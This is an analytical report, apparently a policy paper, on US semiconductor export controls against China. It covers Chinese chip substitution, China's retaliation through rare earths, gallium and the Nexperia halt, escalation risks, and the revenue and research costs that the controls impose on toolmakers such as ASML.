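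The November 2026 rule on foundries made it harder for Chinese designers to order from TSMC or Samsung. Shares in the AI chip designers Enflame and MetaX fell by 20 and 15 per cent on the day it took effect, according to 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reported that by 1 December shares in Huawei's suppliers and in Chinese makers of equipment, packaging and memory were surging. Investors evidently expected the same controls to hurt designers that used foreign factories and help the companies that could replace them.

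A growing domestic share of China's AI chip market does not by itself show that Chinese companies are making more chips. Analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90 per cent of the country's AI chips, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. If China bought one million domestic chips and one million foreign ones, and foreign sales then fell to 100,000, the domestic share would rise from 50 to 91 per cent with no increase in Chinese production.

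Researchers could separate the effect of the controls from that of Beijing's own push by comparing products that Beijing promotes and Washington restricts with similar products that Beijing promotes but Washington doesn't restrict. Suppose Chinese suppliers' share rises from 10 to 30 per cent for restricted machines and from 10 to 22 per cent for unrestricted ones. Beijing's policy and general progress would then account for about 12 points of the 20-point rise, and the controls for about 8. For this estimate to hold, Chinese suppliers' share would need to have followed similar trends in both groups before the controls began.

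It would be hard to compare how quickly China replaces restricted and unrestricted products. The US tends to restrict the products that are hardest to replace, which would make the controls look less effective at spurring replacement. Buyers of unrestricted machines may also switch to Chinese ones because they fear future restrictions, which would hide part of the controls' effect. The Chinese government also directs research money towards whatever the US restricts, so some of its spending is a result of the controls.

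Liu, Liu and colleagues, economists at Fudan, MIT and Harvard, also conclude that export controls can accelerate innovation in the country they target. To show that this amounts to indigenisation, researchers would need to track companies' audited research budgets, patents and, above all, sales of working replacements before and after each control.

Relaxing a control is another way to test whether it was driving Chinese companies' switch to domestic suppliers, since a return to foreign suppliers would suggest that it was. The H200 licences could have been such a test, but Beijing refused most of the chips rather than leaving the choice to Chinese companies. That refusal makes it unlikely that relaxing the controls would end indigenisation.

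## Retaliation and the risk of escalation

Besides building up its own suppliers, China has answered foreign restrictions by withholding goods that other countries need, mainly minerals and simple chips. An ally considering joining the American controls therefore has to weigh what Beijing might cut off, as well as the sales its companies would lose.

### China's own chokepoints

Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. Four of them go into the strongest permanent magnets, which drive electric cars, wind turbines and industrial motors. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the world's supply of these four, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). In 2005 it made about half of the magnets.

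China also refines more than 90 per cent of the world's gallium, the IEA estimates, and about 60 per cent of its germanium. Gallium goes into radar and power chips, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses. Refiners get both as by-products, gallium mostly from aluminium and germanium mostly from zinc, so nobody can open a mine just for them.

Cutting off rare-earth supplies would cost China far less than it would cost its customers. The IEA calculates that a car would cost 0.1 per cent more if rare-earth prices tripled, which implies that rare earths make up about 0.05 per cent of the cost, or $15 for a $30,000 car. A supplier that withholds them gives up $15, while the carmaker may be unable to finish the car.

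The IEA also estimates that full use of China's rare-earth controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure counts the full value of products that contain rare earths, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Factories hold some stocks, and Beijing would probably keep licensing some sales.

| Input | China's share | Prospects for replacement |
|---|---|---|
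| Rare-earth magnets | 94% of production | More than a decade, since existing plants elsewhere, even with planned expansions, would meet under a fifth of demand outside China in 2035 |
| Refined magnet rare earths | 91% of production | Existing plants elsewhere would meet about a quarter of that demand in 2035 |
| Gallium | Over 90% of refining | A few years for the first large plants, with only one or two suppliers of equipment for the highest purity |
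| Germanium | About 60% of refining | A few years, if zinc refiners elsewhere recover more of it |
| Older chips | From about a third to half of factory capacity, depending on the estimate | Months to approve another supplier's chip, but years to build factories |

The times for gallium, germanium and older chips are rough judgements. China's share of older-chip capacity also overstates its leverage, because Chinese factories sell much of their output at home and many other countries make similar chips. A buyer is most exposed when it has approved a part from only one company.

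China's leverage weakens as it is used, as American leverage does. By early 2026 gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, which makes new plants elsewhere easier to finance. Pao (2026) reports in *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* that in August the Pentagon put $174 million into a plant in Australia that should make 100 tonnes of gallium a year. That is roughly a tenth of world output. If the plant lowered China's share from 95 to 85 per cent, a complete cut-off would raise the price to 2.6 times its normal level instead of 4.5 times, as in the earlier worked example.

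Reducing dependence on China for rare earths will take longer. New refineries in the United States and Malaysia helped cut China's share of refining to 85 per cent in 2025, and planned projects could bring it to 70 per cent by 2035, according to Hiru News' *China's rare earth curbs put trillions at risk, says IEA*. Magnet factories are lagging. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for a process that improves magnet performance, and it reportedly charges more than ten times as much as Chinese suppliers.

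### The rare-earth controls of 2025

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals and antimony to the United States.

China then restricted exports of rare earths on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. It required export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong at high temperatures. Shipments fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers temporarily cut production or closed factories. Exports recovered after China granted licences and the United States made concessions, including on chip-design software.

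On 9 October 2025 China went much further. It added five more rare earths and claimed authority over goods made abroad, much as Washington does under its foreign direct product rule. An IEA commentary explained that, from 1 December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to sell products containing Chinese rare earths or made with Chinese rare-earth technology, even within its own country. The threshold was 0.1 per cent of a product's value. The $5 million Japanese etching machine described earlier would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained $5,000 worth of the listed materials. Under the usual American threshold of 25 per cent, the machine would need to contain $1.25 million worth of controlled American parts to fall under US law.

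These rules never took full effect. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and China agreed to suspend them for a year. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended its affiliates rule, which covers companies owned by listed ones. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, Beijing extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It later extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes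 linger* (2026).

Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that, even under the truce, exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven rare earths China restricted in April 2025. Chinese officials can therefore slow deliveries without announcing anything.

So far, industry has lost some weeks of car production and paid much higher prices for certain materials. Chipmakers in the United States and Britain told Pao that they could still get enough material, but with more paperwork. The IEA's estimate, which runs into the trillions, is of potential losses, and no government has published a total for actual losses.

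### Draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that developers have already made public is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

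Controls on AI exports would give Beijing much less leverage than its controls on magnets do. A foreign company that lost access to a Chinese model could switch to an American one, often a better one, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The controls would matter more for keeping know-how and promising companies in China. They could also hurt foreign businesses that run Chinese models on their own computers because the models are cheap and easy to adapt.

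### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that control lights, airbags and power in cars. It produces wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70 per cent of its shipments used to go through a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China. Wingtech had been on the Entity List since December 2024.

The American affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch government used a Cold War emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia. A court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The government denied acting under American pressure. But according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026), court documents record Dutch officials telling Nexperia that it might get an exemption if it replaced Zhang.

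On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting finished chips. By the end of the month, Volkswagen and Volvo were warning that they might have to close factories, and Honda had stopped work at a plant in Mexico. Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker has to test and approve a new part before using it in something like an airbag. On 1 November, after the Trump-Xi meeting, China said it would ease the ban. The Dutch government suspended its order later that month. Carmakers still needed until January 2026 to work around the shortage.

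Nexperia itself has not recovered. The Dutch headquarters has lost access to the Chinese packaging plants, and the Chinese half cannot get European wafers. The head of Nexperia China told Yicai Global that its three main product lines would have a fully domestic supply chain by the end of 2026 (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). An executive in an ownership dispute has reason to sound confident, but the plan is plausible because these chips are easy to make. In November 2026 the Dutch side sued Wingtech and others for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). Its interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thought the two halves could reunite (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026).

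Beijing got much of what it wanted from the Dutch government within seven weeks, but the dispute also hurt Wingtech, whose shares lost more than 70 per cent of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. The dispute is worrying for other allies because an American rule started it and European carmakers suffered the consequences.

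### Japan

China's pressure on Japan began with a dispute over Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on the island could lead Japan's forces to respond in support of the United States. On 6 January 2026 China restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and for any use that might strengthen it. In February it barred such exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list. China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) reported in June that China had added 20 more organisations to each group.

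Chinese customs figures suggest that the measures, which officially concern only military uses, have had a wider effect. Between January and early July, China reported no exports to Japan of dysprosium, terbium, unalloyed yttrium or unalloyed scandium, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. Exports of some tungsten and gallium products stopped for months at a time. Germanium and graphite exports hardly changed, so Beijing was choosing which minerals to restrict.

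Yttrium is the most relevant of these to chipmaking. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching machines with it to keep plasma from eroding them. By October 2026, Japan had only a few months' supply left. Наумова (2026), citing the *Financial Times* in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, reported that yttrium cost $9 a kilogram in China and at least $1,150 elsewhere. Japanese officials asked Washington and large American companies to help persuade Beijing to relax the controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). A long shortage could eventually delay Tokyo Electron's machines, including those it sells to China.

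Japan had already faced Chinese restrictions on rare-earth exports in 2010. Its government and industry responded by working to use less rare earth, and demand is now 30 per cent lower than it was then. After fifteen years of effort, Japan still depends on China for the metals that are hardest to replace. Japan is also one of the few countries outside China that make rare-earth magnets, so its shortages affect other buyers who are trying to depend less on China.

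### Restriction and counter-restriction

Some critics of the controls fear that each restriction will provoke another until trade breaks down or the dispute turns violent. There is good evidence that restrictions provoke further restrictions.

| Event | Chinese response | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| United States restricts memory and chipmaking equipment, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 1 |
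| United States announces worldwide tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | 2 |
| United States issues the affiliates rule, 29 September 2025 | Wider rare-earth rules | 10 |
| Netherlands takes control of Nexperia, 30 September 2025 | Halt to Nexperia's exports from China | 4 |
| Takaichi speaks about Taiwan, 7 November 2025 | Restrictions on dual-use exports to Japan | 60 |

The timing is too regular to be chance, although officials must have spent months drafting the October rules and may have been waiting for an occasion to issue them. Only the first and third of these events were American export controls. Tariffs and a remark about Taiwan had the same effect, so giving up the chip controls would not have prevented the restrictions on mineral exports.

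Not every American restriction leads to a Chinese one. The rules on foundries and rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026, and five days later Beijing extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium. It may still respond, perhaps when its pauses run out in January. In both 2025 disputes with Washington, the two governments stepped back within about three months. But they may also have learned that restrictions win concessions, which would make another round more likely.

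### If Beijing expects access to get worse

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that a country which depends on trade stays peaceful while it expects the trade to continue. If it expects to lose access, it may decide that fighting now is better than growing weaker. One of his cases is Japan, which bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

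Chinese companies expect their access to foreign technology to worsen. They stockpiled machines and memory before the controls took effect, and Chinese buyers have put up with weaker domestic tools partly because Washington might cut off the foreign ones. But these responses are all peaceful, and nobody has shown that the chip controls have made China's leaders more willing to fight. The comparison with Japan in 1941 is also weak. The loss of oil would have left Japan's navy unable to sail within about two years, whereas the loss of the best AI chips slows China's development and use of AI but doesn't stop its factories or armed forces from running.

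### Taiwan

Some argue that TSMC protects Taiwan, because China would lose the chips it buys there if it invaded. By stopping TSMC from making AI chips for Chinese customers, the argument goes, the United States has removed part of that protection. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a version of this argument in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025). He would let Chinese companies buy chips made in Taiwan and restrict chipmaking equipment instead.

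The controls have also changed who would lose most if Taiwan's chip factories stopped. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output in 2026 has about 26 times the computing power of Huawei's. TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's processors, while Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC. A war that closed Taiwan's factories would therefore end most of the American lead in new AI chips, even if China never captured a working machine.

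That calculation shows a possible motive, but there is no public evidence that Chinese leaders reason this way. Their claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC. China still buys many other chips from the island, and an invasion would endanger most of China's foreign trade. Capturing the factories would gain it little, because they need ASML's engineers, Japanese photoresist and American software. The claims that the controls make an invasion more likely and that Taiwan's chips prevent one are both conjecture.

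### Whether dependence or restraint keeps the peace

Mutual dependence seems to limit economic conflict. In 2025 the United States needed rare earths, China needed design software and access to the American market, and both gave way. This is a fairly direct test, though it covers only two disputes in one year. It is much less certain that dependence prevents wars, since Britain and Germany were among each other's largest trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

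Supporters of the controls worry more that restraint invites pressure. China has punished countries that had done nothing to its chip industry. It restricted imports of Norwegian salmon after the Nobel committee honoured a Chinese dissident in 2010, and of Australian barley, wine and coal after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020. An ally that stays out of the chip controls could therefore still come under Chinese pressure.

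It is harder to say whether concessions lead to further demands. Washington suspended the affiliates rule and approved H200 sales, yet Beijing kept its April 2025 licences and extended the truce by only two months. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three meetings with Xi that year. But the October 2025 rules stayed suspended throughout, which was the main thing the United States had bargained for.

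### Answering coercion together

Victor Cha, a political scientist at Georgetown University, proposed in *Collective Resilience* (2023) that countries should promise to retaliate together when China puts economic pressure on any of them. He found that past and present targets of such pressure sold China more than $46 billion worth of goods for which they supplied over 70 per cent of its imports. These countries have a good deal of leverage as a group, although none has much alone.

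Tan applies the idea to Nexperia. The United States and its allies could have warned Beijing that if it stopped the chip shipments, they would all restrict its supply of machine tools, chemical ingredients and aircraft parts. Suppose that reversing the Dutch order was worth 5 units to Beijing and the joint response would have done it 20 units of harm. The threat would have worked if Beijing thought the allies were more than 25 per cent likely to carry it out.

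In October 2025 Beijing might well have seen a smaller chance than that. The allies were in their own tariff disputes with Washington, and German carmakers would have feared losing more supplies and their Chinese customers. Beijing could also say that the Dutch had moved first by taking control of a Chinese company's property, and the allies would have had to agree on whether Beijing's response was coercion. A guarantee could also encourage members to take risks that the others would bear, and other countries might reasonably refuse to suffer for an American rule that nobody had consulted them about.

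The European Union's anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, lets it respond to economic coercion with tariffs, export controls or limits on investment and public contracts. A weighted majority of member states can approve its use, so one or two governments cannot block it. But the European Commission normally has up to four months to investigate, and member states then have about two more to decide whether coercion took place. China began to ease the Nexperia ban after four weeks. The EU could have opened an investigation at once to strengthen its position in talks, but countermeasures would have come long after the carmakers had found other chips.

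Stockpiles work faster and do not depend on anyone's promise to retaliate. The IEA estimates that it would cost countries outside China about $200 million a year to maintain a year's supply of the magnet rare earths they import, and under $900 million to do the same for 11 high-risk materials. Even a brief stoppage in the car industry would cost much more.

Volkswagen was short of finished chips in October 2025, so a mineral stockpile would not have helped it. A stockpile of those chips would also have been cheap. If each car used 500 simple chips at 3 cents apiece, three months' supply for the roughly three million cars the EU builds in that time would have cost $45 million and lasted until carmakers found their workaround in January. It is hard to know which chips to keep, because each model needs particular approved parts. Since carmakers know which parts they need and governments don't,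 requiring carmakers to hold larger stocks would probably work better than a public warehouse.

Tan also wants Washington to warn allies earlier about new controls and to invest with them in packaging plants outside China. Earlier warning would have given carmakers time to buy extra chips, but it might also have given Wingtech time to move Nexperia's technology to China. New packaging plants would address the reliance on Chinese packaging that Beijing exploited. Nexperia already has plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, and if they could have taken over Dongguan's work, a Chinese export ban would have hurt mainly the workers in Dongguan.

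## What the controls cost the countries that impose them

The controls cost the countries that impose them money even when China does not retaliate. Toolmakers and chip designers lose revenue when they cannot sell to China, and they spend an unusually large share of their revenue on research. Industry groups therefore warn that the controls will eventually weaken the technological lead that Washington wants to protect.

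### From lost sales to less research

Suppose a toolmaker has revenue of 100, of which 20 comes from China, and spends 15 per cent of its revenue on research. A ban ends its Chinese sales, but it sells half of those machines elsewhere, so its revenue falls to 90. If it keeps spending the same share on research, its research budget falls by a tenth:

$$
0.15\times 100-0.15\times 90=1.5
$$

Research spending of 15 per cent of sales is realistic. ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026) list research costs of €1.3 billion on sales of €9.3 billion, or 14 per cent.

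If the company resold none of the machines, research spending would fall by 3 instead of 1.5. The company could also keep spending 15 on research and accept lower profits, which a company with ASML's margins could afford for years.

Losing sales in China also leaves a company with fewer machines over which to spread its development costs. A new machine costs the same to develop whether the company sells 100 or 90, so at 90 sales the development cost per machine is 11 per cent higher. A foreign rival that still sells to China doesn't have this handicap.

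Chinese buyers may also drop a supplier whose products they can still legally buy, because they fear losing access to spare parts later. American toolmakers already face this problem, according to The Republic of Agora (2024). In the example, if a control barred 8 of the 20 in Chinese sales and cautious buyers replaced a quarter of the other 12, the company would lose 11 in total.

ASML is at less risk from this for now because Chinese factories have no good alternative to its machines. Caixin reports that its chief executive, Fouquet, thinks Chinese lithography makers have made little progress and lack motivation. A ban would give them more motivation.

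### American suppliers after a customer is listed

Economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts have measured what happens to American companies when BIS restricts one of their Chinese customers. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) used a database of business relationships to find the American suppliers of Chinese organisations that BIS had added to the Entity List or two similar lists. For most of the analysis, they compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The comparison covers the three years before and after each listing.

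| Outcome for the affected suppliers | Change |
|---|---|
| Share price over about 20 days | −2.5% |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Number of employees | −6.6% |
| Operating profit | Fell by a quarter of its average |
| Capital spending | No clear change |

The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and all 156 suppliers in the share-price sample about $130 billion. This is a one-off loss, because a share price reflects all the future profits that investors expect. If investors want a return of 8 per cent, it corresponds to roughly $10 billion less profit a year. Banks also cut their term loans to the affected suppliers, charged them higher interest margins and gave them less time to repay.

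The suppliers lost more Chinese business than the lists required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that other Chinese companies would pass their products on to listed ones. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not make up for the lost business with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

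The listed Chinese companies adjusted more easily. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue rose at their existing suppliers outside the United States, especially those in allied countries. This fits the backfill that the House committee found among toolmakers.

The company accounts in the study end in 2022, so they miss nearly all of the AI boom. The comparison could overstate the damage if American companies without listed customers took some of the lost business, or understate it if those companies also became more cautious about China. The main results don't cover research budgets. Steady capital spending suggests that companies tried to protect long-term investments, but they could still have cut research.

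Investors bear some of the cost too. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns, and that their managers responded by selling shares in exporters to China.

### Two forecasts of American losses

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, commissioned the best-known forecast from Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The forecast, *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020), covers two scenarios. If Washington kept its existing Entity List restrictions, American companies' share of world chip sales would fall from 48 to 40 per cent, mostly within two to three years. If it banned all chip sales to Chinese customers, the share would fall to about 30 per cent and South Korea would take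 the lead.

The first scenario assumed that all American sales to listed companies would stop and that unlisted Chinese buyers would switch suppliers as a precaution where they had alternatives. The unlisted buyers would replace between half and all of their American purchases of a product if a foreign rival already had at least 10 per cent of the world market for it, and none if American companies had more than 90 per cent.

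BCG estimated that companies would lose $36 billion a year in revenue in this scenario. About $27 billion would come from Chinese buyers switching suppliers, and another $8 billion from the effects of research cuts. Research spending would fall by $5 billion if companies kept spending the same share of revenue on it, or by up to $10 billion if they tried to protect returns to shareholders.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) comes from a Washington think tank that argues for keeping chip controls to a minimum. It names no funder but takes much of its data from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). It models four hypothetical scenarios in which American companies lose 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of their Chinese chip sales. A complete loss would cut their revenue by $77 billion and their research spending by $14 billion in the first year.

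ITIF assumes that American companies keep spending 17.7 per cent of revenue on research and find no other buyers for the chips. If they sold half of them elsewhere, as in the worked example, the research loss would be about $7 billion. ITIF also assumes that rivals take over all the lost sales in proportion to their existing market shares. On that assumption, South Korean companies would gain $21 billion, European ones $15 billion, Taiwanese ones $14 billion, Japanese ones $12 billion and Chinese ones only $9 billion.

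The Korean figure is probably much too high. ITIF assumes that American companies have the same share of the Chinese market for every type of chip, which implies they sell $20 billion of memory there each year. Micron is the only large American memory maker, and its worldwide revenue in its 2024 financial year was about $25 billion. Memory accounts for $16 billion of South Korea's predicted gain.

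### How the forecasts have turned out

BCG's main prediction was wrong. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) provides the figures for 2025. LaRocca works for the SIA, which commissioned BCG's forecast.

| American chip companies | 2018 | BCG forecast with Entity List restrictions | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world chip sales | 48% | 40% | 53.4% |
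| Revenue | $226 billion | $190 billion | $425 billion |
| Research spending | About $40 billion | $30–35 billion | $76.8 billion |

The share in 2025 was the highest since 1984, although the restrictions had become much broader than those in BCG's first scenario. Market share is a better test of the forecast than revenue, which is a little unfair to BCG because it applied its projected losses to the 2018 market and did not try to predict its growth. BCG did not foresee the demand for AI processors. It also assumed that sales to listed companies would stop, but BIS licensed many of those sales.

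American companies might have done even better without the controls, so these results don't show that the controls cost nothing. If the companies had taken another $20 billion of sales from foreign rivals in 2025, their share would have been 55.9 per cent.

The New York Fed study and the House investigation both found that business moved to Chinese and allied suppliers, as BCG had predicted. BCG also correctly predicted that the losses would extend beyond listed customers, though the New York Fed study suggests that American sellers' own caution was part of the reason.

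ITIF's forecast for complete decoupling is untested, but its baseline was too low. ITIF expected American chip companies' revenue to reach about $396 billion by 2029 without decoupling, and they passed that in 2025. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* claims more cautiously that lost market share could weaken American companies over time. That remains possible, since research cuts can take years to affect products.

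### The companies most exposed to China

| Company | China's share of revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | 44% | 2024 |
| Applied Materials | 36% | 2024 |
| Lam Research | About a third | Year to June 2025 |
| ASML | About 20% | 2026 forecast |
| Nvidia | 2% | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |

The older figures probably overstate the current exposure of Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials and Lam to China, because China was buying unusually large amounts of equipment in 2024. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 42 per cent a year later, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*.

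ASML warned at the time that its Chinese sales would fall significantly in 2026. If China's share of all ASML sales in 2025 was close to its 33 per cent share of system sales, those sales will fall from about €10.8 billion to €9 billion, while sales in the rest of the world will rise by nearly €14 billion. Chinese sales are uneven, though. Rochefort (2026) reports in *Les ventes d'ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* that they grew by 109 per cent in a single quarter.

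Nvidia's licensed sales of $2.4 billion are equal to about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue that Xinhua reported. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company's forecasts no longer include any such sales. The 2 per cent excludes chips that Nvidia sells to data centres abroad with Chinese customers, so the new restrictions on renting could cost it far more than the loss of direct sales.

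### What the MATCH Act would cost ASML

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. The investment research firm Morningstar then estimated that the bill threatened €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales to China, according to ABC News. That is 15 to 21 per cent of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, or 11 to 16 per cent of the revenue it expects for 2026. Morningstar also thought ASML could sell most of the machines elsewhere.

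JPMorgan's analysts expected the act to leave ASML's revenue 10 per cent below projections and its earnings per share about 12 per cent below (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). Earnings would fall by more than revenue because some costs, including research, don't fall when sales do. In the bank's worst case, ASML would lose up to half of its revenue from servicing immersion machines.

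ASML has a good chance of reselling the machines. Its customers expect demand to exceed supply until at least 2028, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). ASML planned to raise production capacity for immersion machines and standard EUV machines by about 30 per cent in 2027, but has since concluded that this won't be enough.

ASML can't redirect servicing work from China to customers elsewhere, as it could with new machines. IO+ estimates that $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue is at risk. If servicing made up €1.2 billion of €6 billion in lost sales, and ASML sold three-quarters of the remaining €4.8 billion of equipment to other customers, it would lose €2.4 billion, about 5 per cent of its 2026 sales. If it kept research spending at 14 per cent of revenue, its research budget would fall by about €340 million a year.

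### Booms and slumps

Because of the AI boom, the restrictions cost little to companies that already have more orders than they can fill. Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment grew by 15 per cent in 2025, to $135.1 billion, according to SEMI (2026), the equipment makers' trade association. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. ASML can therefore sell machines it doesn't sell to China to other waiting customers.

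The cost would be much higher in a slump. The example below is for a company that can make 100 machines a year.

| | Orders outside China | Orders from China | Sales with China | Sales without China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 110 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Slump | 70 | 20 | 90 | 70 |

Losing China cuts the company's sales by 22 per cent in the slump but does not reduce them in the boom. Chinese orders filled toolmakers' spare capacity in 2023 and could do so again. According to Zhang, Fouquet expects China's factory construction to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

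Building more capacity increases the risk. If the company expanded to 130 machines a year just before the slump, it would still sell only 70 without China and would also have to pay for a bigger factory. Companies would then press their governments harder to relax the controls. By then, some Chinese buyers might have settled on domestic machines and have little reason to come back.

### How the burden falls on different countries

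American toolmakers bore much of the cost of the earlier equipment controls, while ASML and Tokyo Electron increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies. The MATCH Act would correct this imbalance from an American toolmaker's point of view, but from a Dutch point of view it would impose a large loss on a small economy.

Lost sales of €6 billion equal about 0.5 per cent of the Netherlands' annual output of roughly €1.2 trillion. The same percentage of the American economy would be around $150 billion, twice what ITIF expects American chip companies to lose if they leave China completely. This comparison overstates the harm to the Netherlands, because ASML would sell many of the machines to other customers and much of their value comes from foreign suppliers. Some of the loss would fall on Germany, where the suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are based.

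Japan's exposure is spread across more companies. Park notes that Japanese firms rely heavily on Chinese customers, and Japan is already short of minerals that China has withheld. South Korea's memory makers can take over some of Micron's sales of ordinary memory in China, but they have lost most of the legal Chinese market for HBM and cannot freely expand their factories in China. Taiwan's TSMC gave up its Chinese orders for AI chips when other customers were eager for the capacity, so the ban probably cost it little.

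The US government also earns money from some of the sales to China it still allows. Its 25 per cent share of Nvidia's licensed sales would come to about $600 million for the last reported quarter. The Dutch government would get nothing comparable for restricting ASML.

Companies that comply with American rules may also face penalties in China. IO+ reports that under decrees Beijing adopted in 2026, a foreign company risks severe punishment if it drops a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML's service contracts in China make it more exposed to this risk.

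### Weighing the costs against security

Crosignani and colleagues measured only the losses from export controls and found no systematic evidence on how those losses compare with the gains in national security. They also cite a theoretical model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which broad chip restrictions could leave the country that imposes them better off overall. A large loss for exporters therefore does not by itself show that a control is a mistake.

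A fair comparison would count lost profits instead of lost revenue, and leave out purchases that China would have stopped making anyway. It would also count allied companies' gains. If Lam loses a $5 million order to Tokyo Electron, the United States is worse off but the allies as a group may not be. But China still gets its machine, so the control has brought little security. The comparison should also include higher chip prices and the cost of Chinese retaliation.

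The security gain is harder to measure. Analysts can estimate how many fewer AI processors China will have, but they also need to know how much safer that makes other countries. One way around this is to calculate how large the gain would have to be. If ASML lost €2.4 billion of sales and kept about 54 per cent of revenue after production costs, its profit would fall by roughly €1.3 billion, or $1.4 billion, a year. Suppose the danger is a war or attack that would cost $5 trillion. The MATCH Act would cover ASML's loss if it reduced the chance of that happening by 0.03 percentage points a year:

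$$
\frac{1.4\text{ billion}}{5{,}000\text{ billion}}\approx 0.03\%
$$

That threshold is low, but ASML's loss is only part of the cost. A few weeks of disrupted car production could cost more. The act could also reduce security in the long run if it helped China build its own lithography industry much sooner.

The costs and benefits need to be weighed separately for each control and each country. A ban on EUV machines differs greatly from a ban on ordinary pumps in both cost and effect. The allies would share any gain in security, but much of the MATCH Act's cost would fall on the Netherlands, so the act could benefit the allies as a group and still leave the Dutch worse off unless others compensated them.
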